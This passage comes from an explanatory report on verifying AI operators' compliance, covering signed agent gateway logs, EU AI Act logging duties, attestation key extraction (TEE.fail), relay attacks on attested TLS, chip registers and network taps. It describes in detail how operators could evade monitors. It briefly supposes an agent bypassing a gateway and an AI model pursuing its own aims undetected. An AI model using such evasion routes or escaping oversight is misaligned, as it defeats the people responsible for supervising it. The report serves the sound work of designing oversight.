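cMCP includes an experimental sandbox that confines the agent to close such paths. Serial numbers don't reveal a request that bypasses the gateway, because it never gets one. To detect it, the supervisor needs records from someone else. If the bank's own system shows five requests from the agent and the log contains four, one must have taken another route. This check works best when the tool belongs to another organisation with no reason to hide anything.

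Because cMCP normally signs at the end of a session, an operator could perhaps shut down the gateway during a bad session and leave no signed record of it. Signing every call would limit how much of the record is lost. A single gateway may also record only part of an agent's activity. MCP stopped tying an agent's requests to one server in July 2026, and Siddique points out that no single component then observes all of the activity. A supervisor would need to find out how many gateways there are and collect the records from each.

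### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs but doesn't require anyone to sign them. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring while it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on the market, to check that it still complies with the law.

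These articles don't mention signatures, hash chains or attestation. The supervised company holds the logs and gives authorities access on request, so an ordinary text file could qualify if it recorded the right events. Article 15 requires protection against tampering by unauthorised third parties, but not against an operator editing its own log. AgenTrust lists Articles 12 and 15 among the rules that cMCP addresses. A company could use signed records to meet its logging duties, but that would be more than these articles require. Abak states that AIREP doesn't by itself establish compliance with any legal obligation.

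The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. On that timetable, the logging duties don't apply yet. Whether they apply also depends on what a system is for, so an agent that pays a company's invoices wouldn't be high-risk merely because it acts without supervision.

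### What AI providers already have in place

Regulators who wanted more than plain logs could build on technology that providers already use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods for supervising AI models in use, based on evidence from four vendors. For 15 of the methods, the underlying technology was already in commercial production at a major provider. One verification method, which has no counterpart in Ansari's earlier study of hardware, is to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

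The top rating, "currently deployable", means that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step less ready. The sample is small, but it suggests that the count of 15 may be slightly too high.

Ansari then tested the mechanisms against different kinds of adversary, including deployers who subvert attestation or lie about which model they are running. The mechanisms' readiness held only if the deployer cooperated and the users had low to medium capabilities, and none of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions that a model's developer trained into it, while controls on the surrounding platform may survive. A gateway such as cMCP is outside the model, so its rules would still apply after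 fine-tuning, provided that the agent has no other way to reach its tools.

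## Leaked signing keys and relayed reports

The schemes described so far assume that a report with a valid signature came from the chip it names. The assumption fails if somebody copies the chip's key and signs with it elsewhere, or presents one machine's genuine report as another's. In either case, all of the verifier's checks can still succeed.

### Keys extracted from server processors

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that let a person with physical access to a server extract secret keys from its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel products as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. Two slightly earlier attacks on Intel's enclaves had worked only on the third generation. TEE.fail also affected SEV-SNP, the current form of AMD's protected virtual machines. SecurityWeek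 reports that the attack also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on a protected virtual machine running on the processor.

The researchers obtained the attestation signing key from Intel's processors and used it to forge a report with nonsensical code measurements. The forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The review puts the equipment cost at about $1,000 and the time needed at about 15 minutes.

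The Hacker News (2025) describes extracting signing keys from ordinary software running inside an enclave on AMD's processors. The publisher in MITRE's framework and the gateway in cMCP can both keep their signing keys in enclave memory, so someone who stole them could forge telemetry reports without the processor's own key.

Intel replied that its enclaves are still not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published a response. It had advertised protection even against people with physical access to the servers, according to the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

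A manufacturer may still repair a flaw it considers out of scope. In December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced firmware fixes for a different physical attack. The Ritual review says no firmware update can fix the weakness that TEE.fail exploits, because it is in the hardware. In October 2025, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

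Some guidance still treats the keys as safe. In their 2026 draft, Spina and colleagues list the processor's attestation key as "not extractable" and give Intel's quoting enclave as an example. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

### Why a stolen key looks genuine

If someone steals a chip's private key and signs reports on a laptop, a verifier can't distinguish those signatures from the chip's, because a signature depends on the message and the key but not on where it was computed.

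Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out this limit in a scheme from OPAQUE, which releases a model's decryption key only to hardware that the model's builder has approved. An operator with a stolen attestation key could obtain the decryption key and run the model on an unprotected machine. Restricting a model to attested programs would then no longer guarantee that every request passes through the counter.

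A known key leak also helps an operator disown a true report. If a genuine signed report shows that the operator broke a rule, the operator can claim that a thief forged it with the leaked key, much as a host country could have dismissed a seismic record as a forgery in the dispute that Simmons described.

### One stolen key in a fleet of 10,000

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 machines, each with its own chip and key, and extracts the key from one. The manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip's identification number (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The damage from the extracted key depends on whether the supervisor uses that number.

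| Supervisor's rule | Claimed machines the stolen key can sign for |
|---|---|
| Accept any genuine chip | 10,000 |
| Accept any genuine chip, but only one machine per chip number | 1 |
| Accept only chip numbers in a register that names each chip's site | 1, and only the machine the key came from |

If the supervisor accepts any genuine chip, the operator can write 10,000 manifests a minute that report harmless work, sign them with a single key, and use the real machines for something else. Allowing each chip number only once prevents this. The operator could still buy other chips, extract their keys in a workshop, and use those keys to sign for machines in the data centre, unless a register excludes those chips.

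The register should list chip numbers, because the keys change with every firmware security update. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the machine's chip number. The verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence, and this check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Intel offers a similar tool for its own processors, and AMD can issue cloud providers with keys that identify the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register, and the Alliance's members may visit a machine before voting to add it.

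Blockchain networks that run on strangers' computers have already had to restrict who can join. In one of the earlier attacks, researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network and received a secret that the network uses to derive its keys. The Ritual review found that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began doing so.

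A regulator can't copy Sakurai's design unchanged, because it assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the organisation's machines. A supervised AI company has physical access to all of its machines, and if it signed the register itself, it could list chips that are somewhere else. Inspectors would have to match the chip numbers to machines on site.

Even an accurate register doesn't limit the number of thefts, only the damage from each. At 15 minutes per machine, one team could extract 100 keys in 25 hours. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, shows that 1% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10^24 operations in under four months, if each performs 10^15 a second. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With eight GPUs to a server, an operator would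 need the keys of only 13 servers to hide this work.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A relay attack can succeed without a stolen attestation key. It exploits attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Attested TLS is meant to show a client, here the supervisor, that the connection ends inside an enclave. In the simplest relay, machine A runs the approved program and machine B does not:

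1. The supervisor opens an encrypted connection to B and sends a nonce.
2. B forwards the nonce to A.
3. A returns a genuine report containing the nonce.
4. B passes the report to the supervisor, who concludes that the connection ends inside A's enclave.

B can now read whatever the supervisor sends, such as secret test questions, and make up the replies, but it can't change figures that A's hardware has signed, like the flag rate in the earlier worked example. A telemetry system is therefore safer if it signs each report as well as attesting the connection.

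A register of chips also helps if B gives its own name, because the report contains A's chip number and a supervisor who looks up B will notice the mismatch. The register doesn't help if B claims to be A, since the chip number will then match A's entry.

### The flaw reported in 2026

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined systems that send the attestation report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, to test seven ways of linking the report to the connection, and found that all seven allowed relay attacks. The seven differ in what they put in the report: a nonce from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or some combination of these.

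Their explanation is that the client accepts the report before authenticating the server. The attestation may be sound, but nothing reliably ties it to the party at the other end of the connection.

Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, acknowledged the problem in February 2026. The public vulnerability record followed in March, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists other affected products. In September, one supplier, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. The draft describes systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta as still vulnerable, but Meta revised its design paper on 20 October, so the judgement about Meta's system may be out of date.

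Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI had already been through a security audit. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes attestation reports with no timestamp or nonce from the client, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and connection keys and reused them indefinitely. But the audit missed the relay attack. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) notes that the auditors had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

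Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells enclave software, but its distinction fits the evidence, since a relay passes on a report that the hardware signed correctly. A supervisor who relied on the faulty protocol would still be misled.

### Putting the connection's key in the report

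Spina and colleagues require key commitment, in which the enclave creates the key pair for the TLS connection and includes a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The supervisor hashes the public key it receives during the handshake and compares the result with the hash in the report. If B uses its own key, the hashes differ and the supervisor rejects the connection. If B presents A's public key, it can't complete the handshake without A's private key.

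The remedy therefore fails if A's private key leaks. Sardar and colleagues included the server's public key among the values they tested. The key could leak through a physical attack, a bug in the program, or poor random numbers. For example, some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Sakurai argues that a trustworthy site would prevent relays by preventing physical attacks, but deliberately excludes leaks from software bugs.

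A stronger version waits until the handshake is complete, and then puts a value derived from the connection's shared secret in the report. A relay involves two connections, and each has a different secret:

```
Supervisor to B      secret s₁      derived value v₁
B to A               secret s₂      derived value v₂

A's report contains v₂
The supervisor expects v₁ and rejects the report
```

B knows both secrets, but A's program calculates the value itself and doesn't sign one that B supplies, so a leaked connection key no longer helps B. B could still use a leaked attestation key to sign a report containing v₁.

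In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another approach, which is to attest that the server's one-time contribution to the shared secret came from inside the protected virtual machine. Their system holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, and existing applications can use it without changes.

### Load balancers

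Large services place a load balancer in front of their servers to distribute requests. A common type ends the client's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a new connection to one of the servers. The supervisor then sees the load balancer's public key, while the report contains a hash of the enclave's key, so the two don't match even if nobody is cheating. Spina and colleagues write that such intermediaries affect most real deployments.

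If the supervisor ignores the mismatch, a relay can succeed. Spina and colleagues describe three ways to keep the check:

- Use a load balancer that forwards the encrypted data without opening it. This preserves the connection from end to end, but the load balancer can no longer direct requests by their content or screen them for attacks. Spina and colleagues consider this acceptable for many AI services.
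- Set up a second encrypted channel inside the first, and commit to its key in the report. Some companies already do this, but there is no standard for it yet.
- Attest the load balancer as well, and use an attested connection between it and the server. The supervisor then has to trust the load balancer to work correctly.

The last option suits a company that checks its own servers. For a regulator, it adds another machine under the supervised company's control.

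TLS session resumption causes a related problem. It lets a client reconnect without a full handshake, so the supervisor may rely on an attestation from hours before. Spina and colleagues suggest disabling resumption, limiting it to one reporting interval, or checking the current attestation status before sending data.

### Revocation, updates, custody and a second vendor

Revocation works only after somebody notices the theft. A copied key may go unnoticed because the original chip keeps working, and an operator who copied the key on purpose won't report it. If the supervisor keeps its own register of machines, it can remove a tampered server as soon as inspectors find it, without waiting for the manufacturer.

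Firmware updates give a chip new attestation keys, so a supervisor who insists on the latest version can reject a key stolen before the update. The version number has to come from a source the operator can't alter. WhatsApp's software reads it from data signed by AMD, according to Trail of Bits. But the forged Intel report passed as fully up to date, and an operator who still has the server can extract the new key too. With monthly updates, the operator hiding 13 servers would need a little over three hours a month to extract the new keys.

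Intel processors also allow a factory reset, which replaces the platform's identity and invalidates old endorsements. This helps an honest owner recover from key theft, although someone then has to register the machine again.

Physical custody is the most direct defence against key extraction. The Ritual review describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, where an attack would probably need several people and leave traces. At the time of the review, however, attestation reports from Google's protected virtual machines carried no Google signature, so a verifier couldn't distinguish them from reports made in a private basement.

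If the supervised company owns the building, a regulator would need its own seals, cameras or tamper-detecting enclosures, like those around test-ban instruments. Even these wouldn't stop every forgery. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that could let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports without physical access.

Requiring signatures from two vendors forces an attacker to steal two keys only if the signatures are independent. An AI server can already supply one signature from Intel or AMD and another from NVIDIA. The GPU has its own key, but a protected virtual machine on the processor normally collects the GPU's report and attests to the connection between the two chips. TEE.fail defeated the combination because of this dependence. A second signature would add more protection if it came from a separate device that measured the same activity and sent its report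 directly to the supervisor, though an operator with access to both devices could still attack each in turn.

### The dispute over enclaves in AI governance

Enclaves have a long record of failures. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists new flaws in Intel's or AMD's enclaves for every year from 2023 to 2025. Under a treaty, the adversary could also be a government with its own data centres and engineers, and with influence over chip makers. Gloria Z concludes that today's enclaves are unacceptably vulnerable to such an adversary.

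The manufacturer's role is harder to fix than any single flaw. Anyone who controls its certifying keys can produce valid reports without possessing a chip. A register wouldn't help, because the manufacturer could certify a new key under a registered chip number. Gloria Z doubts that a treaty could rely only on manufacturers based in one country and suggests spreading trust over several parties. Chips might eventually derive their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that the manufacturer wouldn't need to create the keys. Open chip designs would let outsiders look for faults.

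Gloria Z nevertheless argues for using enclaves, because most of their flaws are fixable and companies already want them for private AI services. Enclaves could let an auditor confirm that filters and logging are running without reading anyone's conversations. The auditor would combine the signed reports with power and network measurements, surprise challenges, and repeated runs of selected computations. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to keep all this evidence consistent.

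One such challenge requires a GPU to do a quick calculation using the weights of the model it is supposed to be running. If the weights aren't in the GPU's memory, the answer will arrive too late. This would help even when no key has leaked, because an operator can still start a second, unmonitored protected virtual machine on the same server.

The two views differ on whether enclaves add enough to justify their cost, but on either view a signed report isn't sufficient proof today. Sardar and colleagues likewise write that attestation should be one input into the governance of AI agents, because it doesn't show that an agent remains under effective control.

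The case for signed reports is strongest when inspectors can visit. Without attestation, an operator can falsify a machine's report by editing a number. With sound software, a register and key commitment, the operator may have to open the server and extract its key, which seals, cameras or employees could reveal. If 100 of 10,000 machines send forged reports, inspectors who examine 100 machines at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the forging machines, or 95% if they examine 300. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a forged report and that the operator can't restore the machines before they arrive. Inspectors can improve their chances by using evidence that needs no trusted chip, such as traffic measured outside the server, to choose which machines to examine.

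## Network taps: measuring from outside the machine

A supervisor who distrusts a server's reports about itself can instead use a network tap, which copies the traffic on the server's cables without interrupting it. Taps are common outside AI. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic, and telecommunications companies use taps for lawful surveillance.

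Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how two rival governments could use taps to check an agreement on AI. MIRI published the design in 2026 as a working draft and asked readers to find its mistakes. The draft assumes that each government colludes with all its domestic companies and has the best hackers in the world. The agreement might allow only approved models, or ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. GPU data collected by the host could show how much computing an operator used, but that total shows little about whether the operator follows such rules. Cankaya therefore wants a record detailed enough to identify every run of a model.

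### What the tap sends out

The taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. A group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The much heavier traffic between chips in the same group doesn't pass through a tap.

Each tap is a simple device with fixed circuits and, ideally, no software. It hashes small groups of packets without interpreting their contents, and sends the verifier only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the contents. Each hash commits the operator to the data without disclosing it, so the operator can't later present different data.

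The verifier supplies the tap, so the operator needs to know that it isn't leaking secrets. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results with the hashes the tap sent. It also retransmits the tap's signal with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter returns a copy of the retransmitted signal to the verifier's device, which checks that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

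Both sides must hash exactly the same bytes. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options for what to hash, from entire packets to only the payload, the part that carries the content. Operators don't usually store the headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that keeping them would roughly triple the storage needed. But if the tap hashes only payloads, an operator could hide messages in the headers.

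*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that removes hidden channels from headers and timing. Encryption also complicates auditing, because an auditor eventually needs readable text. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya leaves encrypted traffic out of scope but expects that the operator could deposit its keys for later use.

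### A challenge, step by step

The operator writes a manifest, which lists what the servers were doing in each interval. Suppose it claims that an approved model answered users' questions between 14:05 and 14:06, when the servers were really running an unapproved one. The verifier can challenge that interval at any time while the operator still has the data:

1. The verifier selects the hashes for the interval and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated set of computers in the operator's data centre.
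2. The operator supplies the original traffic, the manifest entry and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate systems receive the same data. The operator trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the third. Each hashes the traffic and compares the result with the earlier hashes.
4. Each system runs the approved model on the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones.
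5. Each system checks the content against the agreement's other rules.
6. The systems compare verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they find no problem, the result may contain nothing but the challenged hashes.

In this example, the operator can't invent suitable traffic at step 2 because its hashes wouldn't match. If the operator supplies the real traffic, the approved model gives different answers at step 4.

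If data is missing or a hash is wrong, the operator fails the challenge. A different answer leads to an investigation, because a technical fault could also explain it. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the room, and the parties investigate.

### Repeating the computation

Step 4 works only if faithfully repeating the computation gives the same answer, and rounding can prevent this. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and a small difference in the result can change which word a model picks next.

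Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. A different processor can then imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using a program not yet optimised for speed. Another method, DiFR, tolerates small differences and tests statistically whether the claimed model produced the answer.

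Running a large model requires fast chips that neither government can fully inspect. Each therefore uses a small trusted device to control an ordinary AI chip. The device gives the chip the recorded inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so even a compromised chip can't pass the check by copying it.

### Three hundred random checks

Repeating everything would roughly double the computing needed, so the verifier checks a random sample, as inspectors could do with machines suspected of sending forged reports. If a share *p* of the intervals is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

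```
1 − (1 − p)^n

1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%          1% of intervals false, 300 checks
```

The result hardly depends on the total number of intervals, so a very large data centre doesn't need a larger sample. If all 300 checks succeed, the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the intervals were false, which gives it a risk indicator that the operator did not compute.

| Share of intervals that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
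|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

An operator who cheats in only 0.01% of intervals would probably pass a single audit. With 300 checks a day, the chance of detection would reach 95% after 100 days, which may be too late if the forbidden work took a week.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **Every check of a false interval exposes it.** If the check works only half the time, the chance of detection with 1% false intervals falls from 95% to 78%.
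- **The operator can't predict the sample.** The verifier has to choose at random, after receiving the hashes.
- **The sample covers all activity.** No number of checks will find work that used an untapped cable or another building.
- **A failed check means cheating.** If technical faults spoil 0.1% of honest intervals, an honest operator has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks.

Cankaya relies on deterrence. A government that cheats has to avoid detection every time, so even a moderate chance of being caught may outweigh the gain. This holds only if detection has consequences and the government can't blame a malfunction.

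### Activity that the taps don't see

Taps solve part of the completeness problem. If an operator diverted requests to a second, unmeasured copy of the model behind the same tapped cable, the record would still include those requests. To keep them out of the record, the operator would have to route them around the tap.

**Isolation.** Servers can leak data through radio signals, power lines or sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, with materials costing less than 1% of the monitored cluster. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them entirely. At 1,000 bits a second, copying 100 gigabytes of model weights would take 25 years, but a hidden model could send about 20 words of text a second, enough for many forbidden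 uses. Cankaya lists as an open question how much secret work a given leak rate would allow.

The verifier needs continuous evidence of who enters the building, which devices they touch, and whether anyone has moved a cable. Inspectors also examine randomly chosen splitters and other optical parts. Both sides can check these parts, in a laboratory if necessary, because they contain no digital logic.

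**Accounting for computing resources.** The verifier compares the declared work with what the hardware could have done. If the declared jobs would have used only 60% of the chips' capacity, the operator has to account for the other 40%. Cankaya describes this part only briefly and says others are still working on it.

An operator might hide a second model in memory and use it between declared jobs. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to make the machine erase everything in its memory. The verifier sends a random starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to read a stored number but not to recalculate it. In Amodo's test, recalculating a number took at least 65,536 hashes, and a server's processor could compute about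 41,000 in a millisecond. A processor 60% faster could therefore recalculate numbers in time, and the verifier would have to make the calculation longer to prevent this.

The machine has to erase all its memory and disks at the same time, or the operator could move the hidden model between them. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. Amodo Design estimates from tests on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or about a day with the disks included, so a daily wipe with disks would leave no time for useful work. Amodo hopes to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, which could still hold a small model with about 2 billion 4-bit weights.

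### Prototypes and pilots

No one has yet reported testing the whole design. Optical splitters and fast taps are commercial products, and Cankaya regards hashing at full network speed as mostly solved in research, though no product does it. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from headers and timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the gateway paper, contains a schematic design and a feasibility assessment for two parties who distrust each other. *Fides*, an open-source project, imitates a packet-hashing tap in software, so developers can test the procedure but not the hardware.

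In July 2026, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm had not announced results.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress review by Amodo. The algorithms have advanced well, but the review rates four practical parts as "not on track": securing the computers that repeat the work, reporting results, making sure taps are installed correctly, and physical security. A verifier would depend most on these four parts. Attempts to break the repetition step had not begun.

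Lucid plans to install monitoring equipment on two servers with 16 GPUs in total, and to let a government-funded institute attack it over 18 months. The institute chooses the tests, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. Unlike MIRI's system, Lucid's uses enclaves and signed power readings, and it commits to measurements of the traffic instead of the contents. Lucid warns that 16 GPUs are far from a leading AI cluster and that the system is not good enough for a treaty.

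### Trusting the site instead of the chip

A machine that reports on itself and a network tap require trust in different things:

| | Machine that reports on itself | Network tap |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip and its signing key | The verifier must trust both | The verifier needs to trust neither |
| Measuring device | A program on the operator's machine | A device from the verifier, whose output the operator checks |
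| Installation | A register has to link each chip to its site | Every outgoing cable has to pass through a tap |
| Site | Guards or seals have to prevent key theft | Guards and sensors also have to prevent hidden connections |

The tap has its own signing key and sits in the operator's building. An operator who extracted the key could sign hashes of invented traffic. An operator could also leave the tap alone and feed it harmless traffic from a decoy server while the real servers use another cable, in which case the tap's hashes would be accurate but would not cover the real traffic. MIRI acknowledges that the taps need to be trusted or monitored, and Cankaya assumes guards or cameras for as long as the taps are in use.

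The case for accepting this burden is that people can inspect a cable more easily than a chip. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### Cost and the burden of repetition

Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Taps on the connections between chips, which may be necessary to monitor training, would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. The lower figure assumes that the total traffic is no more than 100 times the expected traffic from users' requests, which nobody has confirmed by measuring traffic in real data centres. The estimates exclude the cost of the guards and the computers that repeat the work.

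A reader of the online draft of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact repetition would slow down all work, legal or not, and drive operators to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and, until methods for checking training are ready, auditing new models after they are trained.

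A cheaper option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, which could block large-scale training but still allow a finished model to run. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits affected training differently from running a finished model. A limit wouldn't show which model the chips are running, so it couldn't enforce a list of approved models.

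### Confidentiality and intrusion

An operator may object that the checking computers handle its weights and its customers' messages, and that the verifier controls one of those computers. Cankaya answers that the data never leave the building, even in encrypted form, and that the operator sees every result before the verifier uses it. A malicious device could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the operator and verifier would agree on a maximum number of faults. Each fault may leak more than one bit, because a device that chooses which one of 1,024 audits to spoil conveys 10 bits with a single fault.

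With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier would not need its own computer on site. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 300 proofs would take 67 GPU-hours, a small amount of computing for a large operator. But current proofs don't reproduce the chips' exact rounding, and they usually require the operator to reveal the model's architecture.

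Foreign guards, cameras and equipment in a country's most valuable data centres are a serious intrusion. Cankaya proposes inspection teams with members from different backgrounds who watch one another, and sensors that send the verifier only an alarm. The draft doesn't settle whether a government would accept this, or where the verifier's end of the connection should be.

### False alarms and undeclared data centres

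Readers also questioned how the verifier would interpret a failed check. Checking whether a model is on the approved list gives a clear answer, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose requires judgement, and Cankaya expects AI programs to make many of these decisions. Such programs will raise false alarms, and one reader argued that an operator could hide violations among them as the verifier gets used to dismissing failures. The draft calls for an agreed procedure for attributing each failure to error or malice, but it doesn't say how to tell which it was. The design is therefore better suited to rules about which models may run than to rules about what people may do with them.

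Another reader pointed out that deterrence may not work on an AI model that pursues its own aims through permitted connections. Its traffic would match the hashes, and repeating the computation would confirm that the approved model had produced it. Only the content check at step 5 could reveal the problem.

The design also can't detect a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A reader argued that the two governments would need a reliable way to track chips first. Cankaya agreed that this is very important but left it out of scope, and expects the solution to be more political than technical.
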